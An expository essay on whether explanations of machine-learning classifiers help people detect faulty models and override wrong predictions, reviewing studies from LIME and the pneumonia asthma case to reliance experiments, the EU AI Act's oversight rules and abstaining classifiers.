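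*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a post-hoc method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding patches of a photograph, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, making copies count more the closer they are to the original. For a photograph, the explanation is the patches with the largest weights in the linear model.

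To find out whether such explanations alert people to a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations.

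| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

The explanations clearly helped the students see what the classifier was using. The evidence that explanations led them to reject it is weaker. Seventeen of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier, and that number rose by only seven after they saw the explanations. The students weren't shown a good classifier, so explanations might have lowered their trust in that too. Being asked the same question twice may also have suggested to them that something was wrong. And since 25 students mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier, at least one must have mentioned snow and trusted it anyway.

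### The pneumonia model

The other founding case began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

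Another method in the project learned readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home without the care that had made them appear safe. A held-out test could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same care, so a model would even score better for making the mistake.

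The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could set its asthma weight to zero or make it positive. They also knew ways to correct the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma feature, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

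This case supports using readable models more than it supports explaining opaque ones, because nobody had an explanation of the networks. The researchers saw that the rules had learned the asthma pattern, inferred that the networks had learned it too, and rejected the networks because they were unreadable.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on the records of 9,847 patients from the project. Besides the usual graph for each feature, it had graphs for ten pairs of features. One of the 56 graphs showed asthma lowering the risk, and they proposed either deleting it or having an expert redraw it. The graphs add up to a score s, which the model turns into a probability of death:

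$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's score and everything else contributes −1.9. The total, −2.2, corresponds to a predicted 10 per cent risk of death. Deleting the asthma graph raises the prediction to 13 per cent, and redrawing the graph so that asthma adds 0.3 raises the prediction to 17 per cent.

### Is the explanation faithful?

The graphs of an additive model are the model itself, so they are faithful to it, but a post-hoc explanation needs checking. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were simple enough for the researchers to know which words mattered, at most ten for any review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words, which is a good result, but classifiers this simple hardly need a post-hoc explanation.

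Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, were able to test larger networks by building in a known fault. They put a tag on every training image of one class, such as a hospital's initials on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as defective if adding the tag to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the tagged class. For a sound network, the figure had to be below 10 per cent. They then compared each network's saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for photographs of dogs that carried the tag:

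| Saliency method | Defective network, which relied on the tag | Sound network, which did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, and the simplest method highlighted it slightly more strongly when the network ignored it. An overseer who relied on the maps would have had about as much reason to reject the sound network as the defective one. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, where scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for defective networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones.

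*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for a similar error using distractors, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every test image of one class. Its proposed correction made explanations more robust to distractors for every dataset and method tested, which suggests that the uncorrected explanations were partly influenced by them.

### Does the explanation expose the fault?

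A faithful explanation of one decision covers only what affected that decision. B uses the district for every applicant, so an explanation of any applicant's result would show this. But if a network relies on a hospital tag, explanations may show it only for images that have one, and an overseer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for such images.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried to solve this by choosing which examples to show. Their procedure sets each word's importance to the square root of its total weight across all the explanations, then repeatedly picks the document that adds the most importance not yet covered. This works well for common faults. But if every weight is 1, a word that matters in 100 documents has an importance of 10 and one that matters in four has an importance of 2. Someone with time for only a few documents may therefore never see the rarer word.

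Adebayo and colleagues imitated an engineer who does not suspect the tag by comparing maps from sound and defective networks on untagged images. They concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no sound network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

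Some faults are hard to see even in the right images. When the spurious feature was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps for defective networks on hand X-rays scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal map. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag when they tested for tags, but when they tested only for bones and joints, the results for sound and defective networks were too similar to tell apart.

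Reading a readable model can also fail to reveal faults. In the pneumonia project, the learned rules included one about asthma but none about chest pain or heart disease. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, the old neural networks probably had similar problems with chest pain and heart disease, but nobody suspected this until the additive model revealed them. Rejecting the networks because they might have unseen faults was therefore a good decision.

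A developer can also surround a fault with accurate but irrelevant information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 per cent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 per cent accurate. All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. One group saw only these, a second also saw the model's accuracy statistics, and a third saw the statistics along with charts of the candidate's scores and descriptions of similar candidates.

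The people who saw everything agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing. The researchers had deliberately left out the importance of each feature, which would have revealed how the model worked. The experiment therefore shows that an overseer should ask what a long explanation omits, but not that people ignore discrimination when an explanation reveals it.

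One response is to search for faults automatically instead of waiting for someone to suspect them. *UNMASK* proposes candidate features for a text classifier and screens each one on examples that have the feature but whose correct label differs from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does when the feature is absent, the feature remains suspect. On the bank's 1,000 test applications, this screen would look at people from listed districts who failed to repay. B approves all of them, and so does A, because the two agree on every test application. The screen alone would therefore raise the same suspicion about both. *UNMASK*'s second step uses altered inputs, and changing only an applicant's district would distinguish B from A.

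### Does the overseer recognise the fault?

The students recognised snow as a bad reason because everyone knows that a wolf doesn't need snow to be a wolf. The asthma rule was also obviously suspicious to anyone with medical knowledge. Other patterns in the pneumonia model are much harder to judge. The predicted risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have affected people's activity or health insurance at 67. At 86, doctors may treat patients differently, or the jump may be an accident of the model. The model also predicts a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease. The researchers suspect the same cause as with asthma, but say this needs further investigation.

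In these cases, the explanation gives the overseer a question to investigate rather than grounds to reject the classifier. Answering that question may require facts about how hospitals treated patients, which are not in the model or its training data.

An overseer can also have too much material to examine. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms. The researchers discussed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk for each of three patients. This is a sensible way to understand a prediction, but a committee doing the same could easily miss a fault that affected other patients.

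### Do people reject bad classifiers and keep good ones?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran another experiment that did include a better classifier. Two classifiers labeled online posts as Christian or atheist. One learned from the original posts, which included giveaways such as authors' names, and the other learned from copies with many of these giveaways removed. The first did better on held-out posts but worse on a new collection of religious and atheist websites.

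| Accuracy | Trained on original posts | Trained on cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| New websites | 57.3% | 69.0% |

People recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. A blog summary of the paper, also called *Why should I trust you?* (2016), reports that 89 per cent chose correctly when they saw LIME explanations of well-chosen examples. This is the best evidence that explanations can improve the choice of a classifier, since choosing by test score would have led to the wrong one. But the participants knew they had to choose one of two classifiers, whereas an overseer usually has one and must decide whether it is good enough. A giveaway such as an author's name is also easy to spot in a list of words.

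*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a task closer to this, in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with each model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
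|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them did not treat this as decisive and still recommended the model. With two of the three methods, however, the typical rating was two points lower for this model than for the sound one, so the maps may have helped. Because everyone saw maps, we cannot tell from this study how much they helped.

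The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a comparison group that saw only predictions. About half of the study's 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. Besides SmoothGrad maps and TCAV, they tested influence functions, which list the training examples that most affected a prediction.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
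|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV clearly rejected the defective model, and only when they were warned. When warned, they were also lukewarm about the sound model. The researchers conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

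The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the sound model one point above the defective one, whether or not they had a warning, while those who saw only predictions never rated it higher. This difference could help a bank choose between two classifiers, but a rating of 3 does not keep a defective one out of use.

More recent experiments tend to measure something close to this decision. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers that made the same decisions on five images and differed only in their explanations, a choice like the one between A and B. But the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. People could therefore choose well by recognising reasonable explanations, but their success doesn't establish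 that more accurate classifiers usually have them.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the husky and wolf example in one scenario, but asked people to predict a classifier's answers. It found that uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reported an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust when people look at visual explanations of biased models. This is encouraging, since people who understand a biased model should trust it less, but they may trust it less without deciding to reject it.

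This gap is common. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations had mixed effects on trust and on how well people understood the model when tested. Only 15 of the papers measured whether people could detect undesired behaviour.

### What rejection costs

Rejecting a classifier can mean replacing it with one that makes more mistakes. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses this loss of accuracy without defining interpretability. It assumes only that someone can judge whether each possible classifier is acceptable, and that the judgement does not depend on the training examples. In one of its examples, people reject an image classifier unless they find its explanation, the regions it highlights, sensible.

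Let H be the set of classifiers that training could choose from, and let h be the one it chooses. The error rate R(h) on new cases then has two parts:

$$R(h) = \underbrace{\min_{h' \in H} R(h')}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(h) - \min_{h' \in H} R(h')}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. Removing unacceptable classifiers cannot lower it, and may raise it if the best one is among those removed. The estimation error arises because training uses a limited number of examples and may pick a classifier that fits them by luck. A smaller set of classifiers leaves fewer chances for this, so the restriction often lowers the estimation error. A standard upper limit on this error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

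Here is an invented example for the bank, in which the estimation error shrinks at exactly that rate:

| Error rate | 1,000 past loans | 25,000 past loans |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier allowed | 8% + 7% = 15% | 8% + 1.4% = 9.4% |
| Only acceptable classifiers | 10% + 2% = 12% | 10% + 0.4% = 10.4% |

The restriction makes the bank's decisions more accurate with 1,000 loans but lowers their accuracy by one percentage point with 25,000. Interpretability therefore reduces accuracy in some cases but not all.

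Restricting a classifier's form can also make it harder to train. Suppose a bank wants a rule that approves anyone who meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption, no program can always learn such rules in polynomial time if it must write them in this form. A program can do so if it may instead write the rule as one long list of conditions, each satisfied by any of three facts. But with 40 yes-or-no inputs there are 512,000 such conditions, so the resulting rule may be unreadable.

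In practice, the price depends on how many good alternatives there are. Researchers call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one a *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If R̂ is the error rate on the available data and ε is the loss an overseer would tolerate, the set is

$$\big\{\, h \in H : \hat{R}(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} \hat{R}(h') + \varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

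A and B make the same number of mistakes on the bank's test, so they are either both in this set or both outside it. If they are in it, the committee can reject B because it uses postcodes and keep A without more mistakes on the test. Dziugaite and colleagues credit Semenova and Rudin with a theoretical tool for identifying problems that have a simple and accurate model.

Models in such a set can perform very differently in use. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added misleading words to product reviews and trained pairs of classifiers until their validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. They kept pairs whose accuracy differed by at least 5 points on test data where the misleading words no longer helped. An overseer who can recognise and reject the worse classifier in such a pair gives up at most 0.1 points of validation accuracy and gains at least 5 points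 on the test data.

The pneumonia study gives a published example with real data. Caruana and colleagues report these results on 4,352 test patients:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |

All five are within 0.015 of each other. A hospital could reject the random forest and the boosted trees because nobody can read them, and lose nothing, since the additive models did slightly better. The 1990s project lost much more on its other dataset, where choosing logistic regression over neural networks lowered the AUC by 0.09. The loss in AUC from rejecting an opaque model therefore depends partly on which readable models people have invented.

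However, choosing another accurate model does not help if it has the same fault. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers risk, because the pattern was in the data. A hospital that rejected one of them and took the next most accurate would probably get the same mistake. It would have to correct the model or collect different data. A corrected model might score worse on the old test data, in which asthmatics had received intensive care, even if it was safer for deciding whom to admit.

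## Overriding single predictions with the help of explanations

A bank that keeps classifier A must expect about one in ten of its predictions to be wrong. Loan officers could correct some of these errors by overriding single predictions, and explanations might help them decide which ones. Researchers call the aim *appropriate reliance*, which means following the classifier when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and overriding a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, so a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

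### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are right, first without explanations and then, on a comparable set, with them. These counts are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right prediction | 720 | 810 |
| Overrides a right prediction | 180 | 90 |
| Follows a wrong prediction | 40 | 70 |
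| Overrides a wrong prediction | 60 | 30 |
| **Agrees with the classifier** | 760 | 880 |
| **Decides correctly** | 780 | 840 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the classifier more often and makes 60 more correct decisions, but catches only half as many of the classifier's mistakes. A bank that measured only agreement or accuracy would conclude that its oversight had improved.

Let p be the classifier's accuracy, a the share of right predictions that the officer follows, and o the share of wrong predictions that the officer overrides. The officer's accuracy is then

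$$p\,a + (1-p)\,o.$$

If the officer just becomes more inclined to agree, so that a rises by t and o falls by t, accuracy changes by t(2p − 1), which is a gain whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. An officer who stopped reading the files and always agreed would get 900 decisions right, more than in either column.

The bank might still want the overrides if the 100 wrong predictions mostly concern one kind of applicant, or if each does far more harm than a needless override. The bank has to measure a and o separately to find out whether explanations help with those cases.

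### The theoretical case for explanations

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, treat the classifier and the person as two detectors, like two sensors watching for the same event. The classifier has some evidence x₁, such as the application form, and the person has other evidence x₂, such as an interview. The classifier works out how many times more probable its evidence is for someone who will repay (Y = 1) than for someone who will not (Y = 0):

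$$\Lambda(x_1) = \frac{f(x_1 \mid Y=1)}{f(x_1 \mid Y=0)}$$

It then reports only which of k bands this ratio falls into. A black box has two bands, "approve" and "decline". Varshney and colleagues represent an interpretable classifier as one with more than two. The person combines the reported band with x₂ to make the final decision.

Here is an invented example with four bands, in which half of all applicants will repay.

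| Classifier's report | Per 100 who will repay | Per 100 who will not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm approval | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Weak approval | 20 | 15 | 1.33 |
| Weak refusal | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Firm refusal | 5 | 60 | 0.08 |

Suppose interviews go well for 70 per cent of those who will repay and 30 per cent of those who will not. A bad interview then multiplies the odds of repayment by 30/70, or about 0.43. If the classifier reports only "approve", which covers the top two rows, the odds are 80/20, or 4, and a bad interview lowers them to 1.7. These odds still favour approval, so the officer should never override, and 20 per cent of decisions will be wrong. With all four reports, a bad interview lowers the odds for a weak approval from 1.33 to 0.57, and the officer should decline. Likewise, the officer should approve an applicant who has a weak refusal but a good interview. These overrides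 reduce the error rate to 15.5 per cent.

The general result uses a quantity called Chernoff information. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of report j for the two kinds of applicant, the classifier's report contributes

$$C = -\log \min_{0<\lambda<1} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{\,1-\lambda}\, q_j^{\,\lambda}.$$

In the example, C is 0.22 with two bands and 0.37 with four. Varshney and colleagues prove that more bands give a larger C, which raises the limit on how fast the error rate can fall as independent evidence accumulates. They conclude that a person with an interpretable classifier outperforms a person with a black box, however poor the person's own evidence is. This is too strong for a single decision. If interviews went well for 55 per cent of those who will repay and 45 per cent of the others, a bad interview should not overturn even a weak approval, and the error rate would be 20 per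 cent with two bands or four.

The proof also assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent given whether the applicant will repay. An officer who reads the same application form as the classifier violates this assumption. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conjecture that their main conclusion would still hold. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish an interpretable classifier from a black box that reports a confidence score, so the theorem is as much an argument for showing confidence as for explaining predictions.

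The most doubtful assumption is that the person combines the evidence perfectly. The officer in the example has to know how informative each report and each interview is, and has to override a weak approval after a bad interview but let a firm one stand. An officer who gave the classifier's report too much weight could do worse with four bands than an ideal officer would with two.

### Noticing a readable model's mistakes

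In the experiments with New York flats by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people fell well short of this ideal. On ordinary flats, people who had the model's help estimated prices better than those who had none, but on average they would have done better still by using the model's estimates unchanged. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights.

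The model greatly overpriced one real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had the model's help estimated this flat's price less accurately than people who didn't, and seeing the model's weights made their estimates even worse. Seeing the weights also worsened estimates for the flat with three bathrooms.

The procedure was one possible cause. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed the inflated price more accurately, so they may have anchored on a number that was too high. In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before hearing about any model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out both the guess and the early estimate, and the harm returned. Anchoring on the guess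 therefore can't be the whole cause, which supports the researchers' other suggestion, that the weights distract people from the flat.

A bank could easily adopt the third experiment's procedure by asking officers to record a decision before they see the classifier's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend testing this, along with hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. They did not compare the two procedures within one experiment, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the results.

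### Faulty explanations

If people use explanations to decide when to override a model's prediction, a bad explanation should make them more suspicious of it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some participants saw an accurate model's prediction with that model's saliency map, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Others saw the same prediction with a map from a second model trained to rely partly on background brightness. Another group saw random blobs away from the face.

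| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction as a range of ages | 8.0 |

The model's predictions clearly helped people guess ages, but the explanation maps made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how closely they followed the model, even when its prediction was poor. People rated the accurate maps 5.37 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they were, and the random maps 4.71. One participant noticed that the model was bad at finding the face, but followed its predictions anyway because the ages sounded mostly right.

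That participant had a point, because the predictions came from the accurate model whichever map appeared beside them. Ignoring the random maps was harmless in this experiment, but people who ignore such maps would also miss a genuine warning. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, with the random maps moving people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the model's.

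The range of ages is the closest of these displays to Varshney and colleagues' extra bands, because a wide range showed that the model was unsure. The range did as well as the accurate map, but so did introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, which gave people no information about any prediction.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested warnings of this kind on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made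 systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and this gain could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is possible, but a full recovery is very unlikely.

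According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations exposed the model's fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These clinicians had the training to know that bone density doesn't cause respiratory failure. They were also free to ignore the model, and their accuracy without it shows that many of them could have reached the right diagnosis alone. An explanation can therefore give clinicians good reason to override a prediction without leading them to do so.

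### Following more and correcting less

Overall accuracy does not show whether a display helps people catch mistakes, so Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted how often people followed or overrode the advice when it was right and when it was wrong. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, which judged each advertisement once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Each person judged 16 cars, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the overall advice was right for 75 per cent of them.

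Everyone saw the overall advice. Some also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The figures are percentages of all decisions.

| Added to the overall advice | Followed right advice | Overrode right advice | Followed wrong advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Separate assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
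| Explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

The share of correct decisions was five points higher with the richest display than with the plainest. But people overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice with the richest display, compared with 43.8 per cent with the plainest. Like the invented loan officer, they agreed more often with the advice whether it was right or wrong, and most of it was right.

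The separate assessments caused most of the harm. Showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often by a similar amount, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations therefore seem to improve accuracy slightly, but there is no sign that they helped anyone spot an error.

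The separate assessments changed people's behaviour only when the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same answer. Participants treated this agreement as confirmation, which is often reasonable in ordinary life, but the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Conflicting assessments might have prompted people to look more closely at the car, but they did not change people's behaviour.

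Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that are correct, and the explanations increased that share. Raees and Papangelis prefer a stricter sense, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. None of the displays helped by that standard. Every group scored below the 75 per cent its members would have got by always following the advice. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

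### The overall picture

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Haag measured effects in standard deviations to compare studies with different tasks.

| People with predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
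| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy between participants was 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, predictions with explanations would make people about six points more accurate than they are unaided, and only about one of those points would come from the explanations.

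Even that point is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the fact. Adding explanations to predictions had an average effect of 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The benefit over no support did not shrink in this way, so the doubt is only about what explanations add to predictions.

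Haag measures the share of correct decisions, so the small gain could come entirely from people agreeing more often with classifiers that are usually right. Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that had measured over-reliance or under-reliance directly and found only 22. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven of them, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Almost all the participants were novices.

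Other kinds of explanation might do better. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and found several in which clinicians made better decisions when explanations used similar past cases or familiar medical concepts. Feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. However, Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, and Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence in their field as methodologically fragile.

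### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless relies on people to catch mistakes. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. This requirement applies particularly to systems that make recommendations to a human decision-maker, such as a classifier that advises a loan officer.

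None of this binds lenders yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems, by 16 months to December 2027 (National Law Review). High-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, the later of the two dates given in Paul, Weiss's *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

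The experiments suggest that the powers in Article 14 will not be enough alone. Every participant could disregard the model. The clinicians also had an interpretation tool, but they still followed a biased model and made errors they would otherwise have avoided. Awareness of automation bias may help, but none of these experiments tested a general warning about it. The warning that worked for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues appeared beside a particular flat and pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could train every officer about automation bias without giving them warnings about specific cases like this.

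But an override has purposes besides accuracy. It lets an officer stop an absurd decision that no test had anticipated, and it gives someone like Clarke, the engineer whom classifier B declines because of a postcode, a person to appeal to. The harder problem is directing the officer's attention to the right files. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, observe that the Act contains little about how oversight should take place, and they propose a way to do this.

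### Classifiers that hand over doubtful cases

An abstaining classifier passes some cases to a person instead of classifying them itself. It usually abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, which developers set according to how many cases people have time to review. Abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining cases but can treat groups unequally. Lenders and colleagues had a classifier predict from census-type data whether people had high incomes, and let it abstain on about a fifth of them. Accuracy rose from 78 to 83 per cent. But the classifier became better at recognising high earners only among white men, and the rate at which it missed them differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women.

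Their own method, IFAC, also looks for unfair predictions. It first finds groups that the classifier seems to treat badly, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. For a person in such a group, it finds the ten most similar white men in the data and the ten most similar people who are not white men. If the share with high incomes differs between these two sets by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair. It hands over unfair predictions the classifier is confident about and fair ones the classifier is unsure about. Accuracy was 80 percent, and the largest gap between groups in the share of high earners missed fell to 20 percentage points.

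The reviewer receives the comparison along with the case. In one example, the classifier predicted a low income for a black woman although most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of those men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer could reasonably let the prediction stand. In a second example, the men matched the woman on education and hours, so the reviewer would have good reason to override the prediction. The comparison is more useful than a saliency map because the reviewer can check it against facts in the file.

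Lenders and colleagues did no user study, so it is unknown whether reviewers would decide better. IFAC also reverses some predictions when they seem both unfair and uncertain, and no person reviews those reversals. This is odd for a method meant to support human oversight, although the settings in the main experiments were meant to keep such reversals rare.

A classifier can also abstain because it has no good explanation. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a system that learns to score explanations using measures of faithfulness and stability (how much repeated explanations of the same prediction agree), along with people's judgements of quality. If the score is too low, the user sees neither the prediction nor the explanation and decides the case unaided.

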